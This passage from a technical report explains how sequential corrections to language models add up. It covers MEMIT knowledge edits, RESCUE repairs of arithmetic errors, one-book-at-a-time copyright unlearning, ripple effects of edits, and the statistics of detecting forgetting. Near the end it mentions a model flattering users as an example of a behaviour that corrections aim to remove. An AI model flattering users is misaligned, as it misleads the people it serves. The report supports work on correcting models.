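where A is λK₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one. The matrix A summarises all the earlier keys, so the editor doesn't have to store them. The term v − Wk takes account of what earlier edits already do to the new key.

A made-up example with a single weight shows why this record matters. The weight starts at 0. Every edit has a key of 1 and a target output of 1, and the facts to be preserved pull the weight back towards 0 as strongly as one edit pulls it towards 1. The table gives the weight after different numbers of edits.

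| Edits | Editor ignores earlier edits | Editor protects earlier keys | Editor matches a single batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

In the formulas that Liu and colleagues analyse, the editors without the correction measure each requested change from the original model, so here they keep adding to a weight that is already large enough. The three columns grow in proportion to the number of edits, with the logarithm of that number, or only up to a fixed ceiling, as the paper's worst-case limits allow.

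On Qwen3-8B, MEMIT with the new update succeeded on 98.8% of edits after 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. However, because the update matches the result of a batch edit, it also has the batch edit's faults. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and ended at 8.8%.

The match is exact only when the editor changes one layer or treats each layer independently. It also requires an objective made of squared errors in the weights, which a single matrix can summarise. Fine-tuning a whole network on conversations has no such exact summary, and elastic weight consolidation keeps only a rough one.

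Small losses of earlier corrections can add up over many stages. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then retested the early ones. Its own method retained them best, but scored only 71.2 out of 100 on the first 500. If all 500 had worked at first and each of the 95 later batches had undone the same share of those left, the loss would have been about 0.36% per batch. That is fewer than two of the 500 facts, which a developer would hardly notice after a single batch.

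Some newer editors work for many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested up to 2 million edits, applied 100 at a time, and its editor remained effective. Several earlier editors scored near zero on Mistral-7B after about 20,000 edits.

### Five reasoning errors in turn

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repairs recurring errors in arithmetic problems, such as mistakes in averaging a set of scores after dropping the lowest. To find the rows of the network's matrices that contribute to an error, the method switches rows off and selects those whose removal lets the model solve problems it had failed without spoiling answers it had got right. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers refines the selection, and a final check restores any rows that didn't need to be off. The method then trains only the selected rows, which made up between 0.26% and 0.74% of the candidates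 when the researchers repaired one error pattern alone.

Five patterns were repaired in sequence on each of two models, and all five were tested after every stage. The average score rose steadily, from 1.8% to 90.8% on Qwen3-8B and from 19.6% to 92.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how well each repair lasted. The patterns differ between the two models.

| Pattern, in order of repair | Qwen: original | Qwen: after its own stage | Qwen: after all five | Llama: original | Llama: after its own stage | Llama: after all five |
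|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 93 | 99 | 1 | 95 | 91 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 36 | 87 | 79 |
| 3 | 4 | 97 | 89 | 6 | 100 | 94 |
| 4 | 2 | 94 | 91 | 31 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 | 76 | 76 | 24 | 100 | 100 |

Across the first four repairs, forgetting averaged 1.5 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama, and no repair lost more than eight points. These losses are small, but the test was easy because each pattern's 100 problems shared one solution method and differed mainly in names, settings and numbers, and the training set included four fifths of them. In a separate test on the original models, Liu and colleagues switched off the rows found with the old wording and measured accuracy on reworded problems. Qwen's accuracy rose by an average of 15 points, compared with 87 on the original problems. Llama's rose by 46 points on the reworded problems and 75 on the originals. The repairs therefore depended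 partly on wording, especially on Qwen.

Five repairs barely changed Qwen's results on public benchmarks. It still scored 80% on GSM8K, the set of school problems from which the patterns came, and 75% on the harder MATH-500. Its average on eight other tests fell from 66.6% to 66.3%. Llama improved from 73% to 76% on GSM8K but fell from 48% to 42% on MATH-500, and its average on the other tests fell from 62.4% to 60.4%. When the researchers made each Llama repair alone on the original model, MATH-500 never fell by more than two points, so a developer who tested the repairs only individually would not have expected the six-point drop after all five.

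In the same study, repairing a mixed set of arithmetic errors together fixed only 53.5% of the cases on Qwen, but it raised GSM8K from 80% to 91%, whereas the five separate repairs had left it unchanged. Llama reached 77% on GSM8K, about the same as after the five repairs. The mixed set contained different problems, so this doesn't directly compare repairing errors together with repairing them one at a time. Still, Qwen's result suggests that a correction may generalise better if its examples vary more.

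### Removing books one at a time

Corrections can also remove something a model has learned. If copyright holders send requests at different times, a developer may have to remove one book after another, which researchers call sequential unlearning. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten Project Gutenberg books as stand-ins for copyrighted books, then removed all ten from Llama-3.1-8B, one per stage, and six from Mistral-7B.

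Several methods worked at first but later severely damaged the model. One of them fine-tunes a copy of the model on each book to be unlearned, then subtracts the resulting change in weights (the task vector) from the model. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was still 66.2% after the first book, but it fell to 48.9% after the fifth and 0% after the tenth. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the book, lowered accuracy to 58.2% after one book and 31.0% after five.

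Testing on a single benchmark could also fail to reveal the collapse. Gradient difference adds training on other books to limit the damage. The model trained this way kept a stable MMLU score, but its conversation rating fell from 8.0 to 4.9 out of 10 between the fourth and fifth books.

Dou and colleagues propose a gentler version of subtraction that adds mismatched passages to the fine-tuning step and changes only the weights with the largest gradients. With one choice of settings, MMLU accuracy fell slowly, from 66.3% after the first book to 63.0% after the sixth. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a tenth after the fifth book, which probably reduced the later damage.

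With every unlearning method tested, the overlap between the model's continuations and the text of a book it had unlearned could rise again after it unlearned other books. The search skill in *ACLArena* recovered in a similar way, but the recovery of a book's text undoes the correction.

The amount of unlearning was small. Before any removal, the model's continuations of the first book had a word-overlap score of 27.2%, compared with 23.5% for books outside the set. The gentler method lowered the first book's score to about 25%. All of these runs removed the books one after another, so they don't show whether removing all ten together would have done less harm.

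### From facts to behaviours

Editors like MEMIT can't be applied directly to a requirement such as "does not flatter users", because they get the key for each edit from the name of the fact's subject. Flattery can occur in replies about a poem, a business plan or a medical worry, which share no word that could supply a key.

This breadth probably makes behavioural corrections interfere with each other more than factual edits do. Edits to unrelated facts use different keys, so one matrix can hold thousands of them. Behavioural requirements often apply to the same answer. For example, a reply to the author of a weak business plan may have to avoid flattery, invented market figures and a needless refusal. This is closer to the one-weight example, where every edit used the same key. A model that can absorb 10,000 new facts might therefore struggle with far fewer behavioural corrections. But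 behavioural corrections sometimes help each other, as instruction following and honesty did in the DPO experiments, while one new fact seldom helps a model learn another.

Correcting even a single fact can affect others. If a footballer changes teams, the model should also update facts that depend on the team, but not the player's nationality. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five knowledge-editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, about 63% of the related facts changed as they should, and about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. Disruption was more common where the facts to be preserved were close together in the model's internal representation.

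Checking also takes more work as the number of corrections grows. Three corrections form three pairs that might interfere, ten form 45, and 50 form 1,225. Testing 50 requirements after each of 50 stages produces 2,500 scores, some of which will look like failures by chance. If each test gives a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 6% of test rounds with three requirements will include at least one false alarm. With 50 requirements, about 64% will, so the developer needs larger tests or repeated runs to tell real forgetting from noise.
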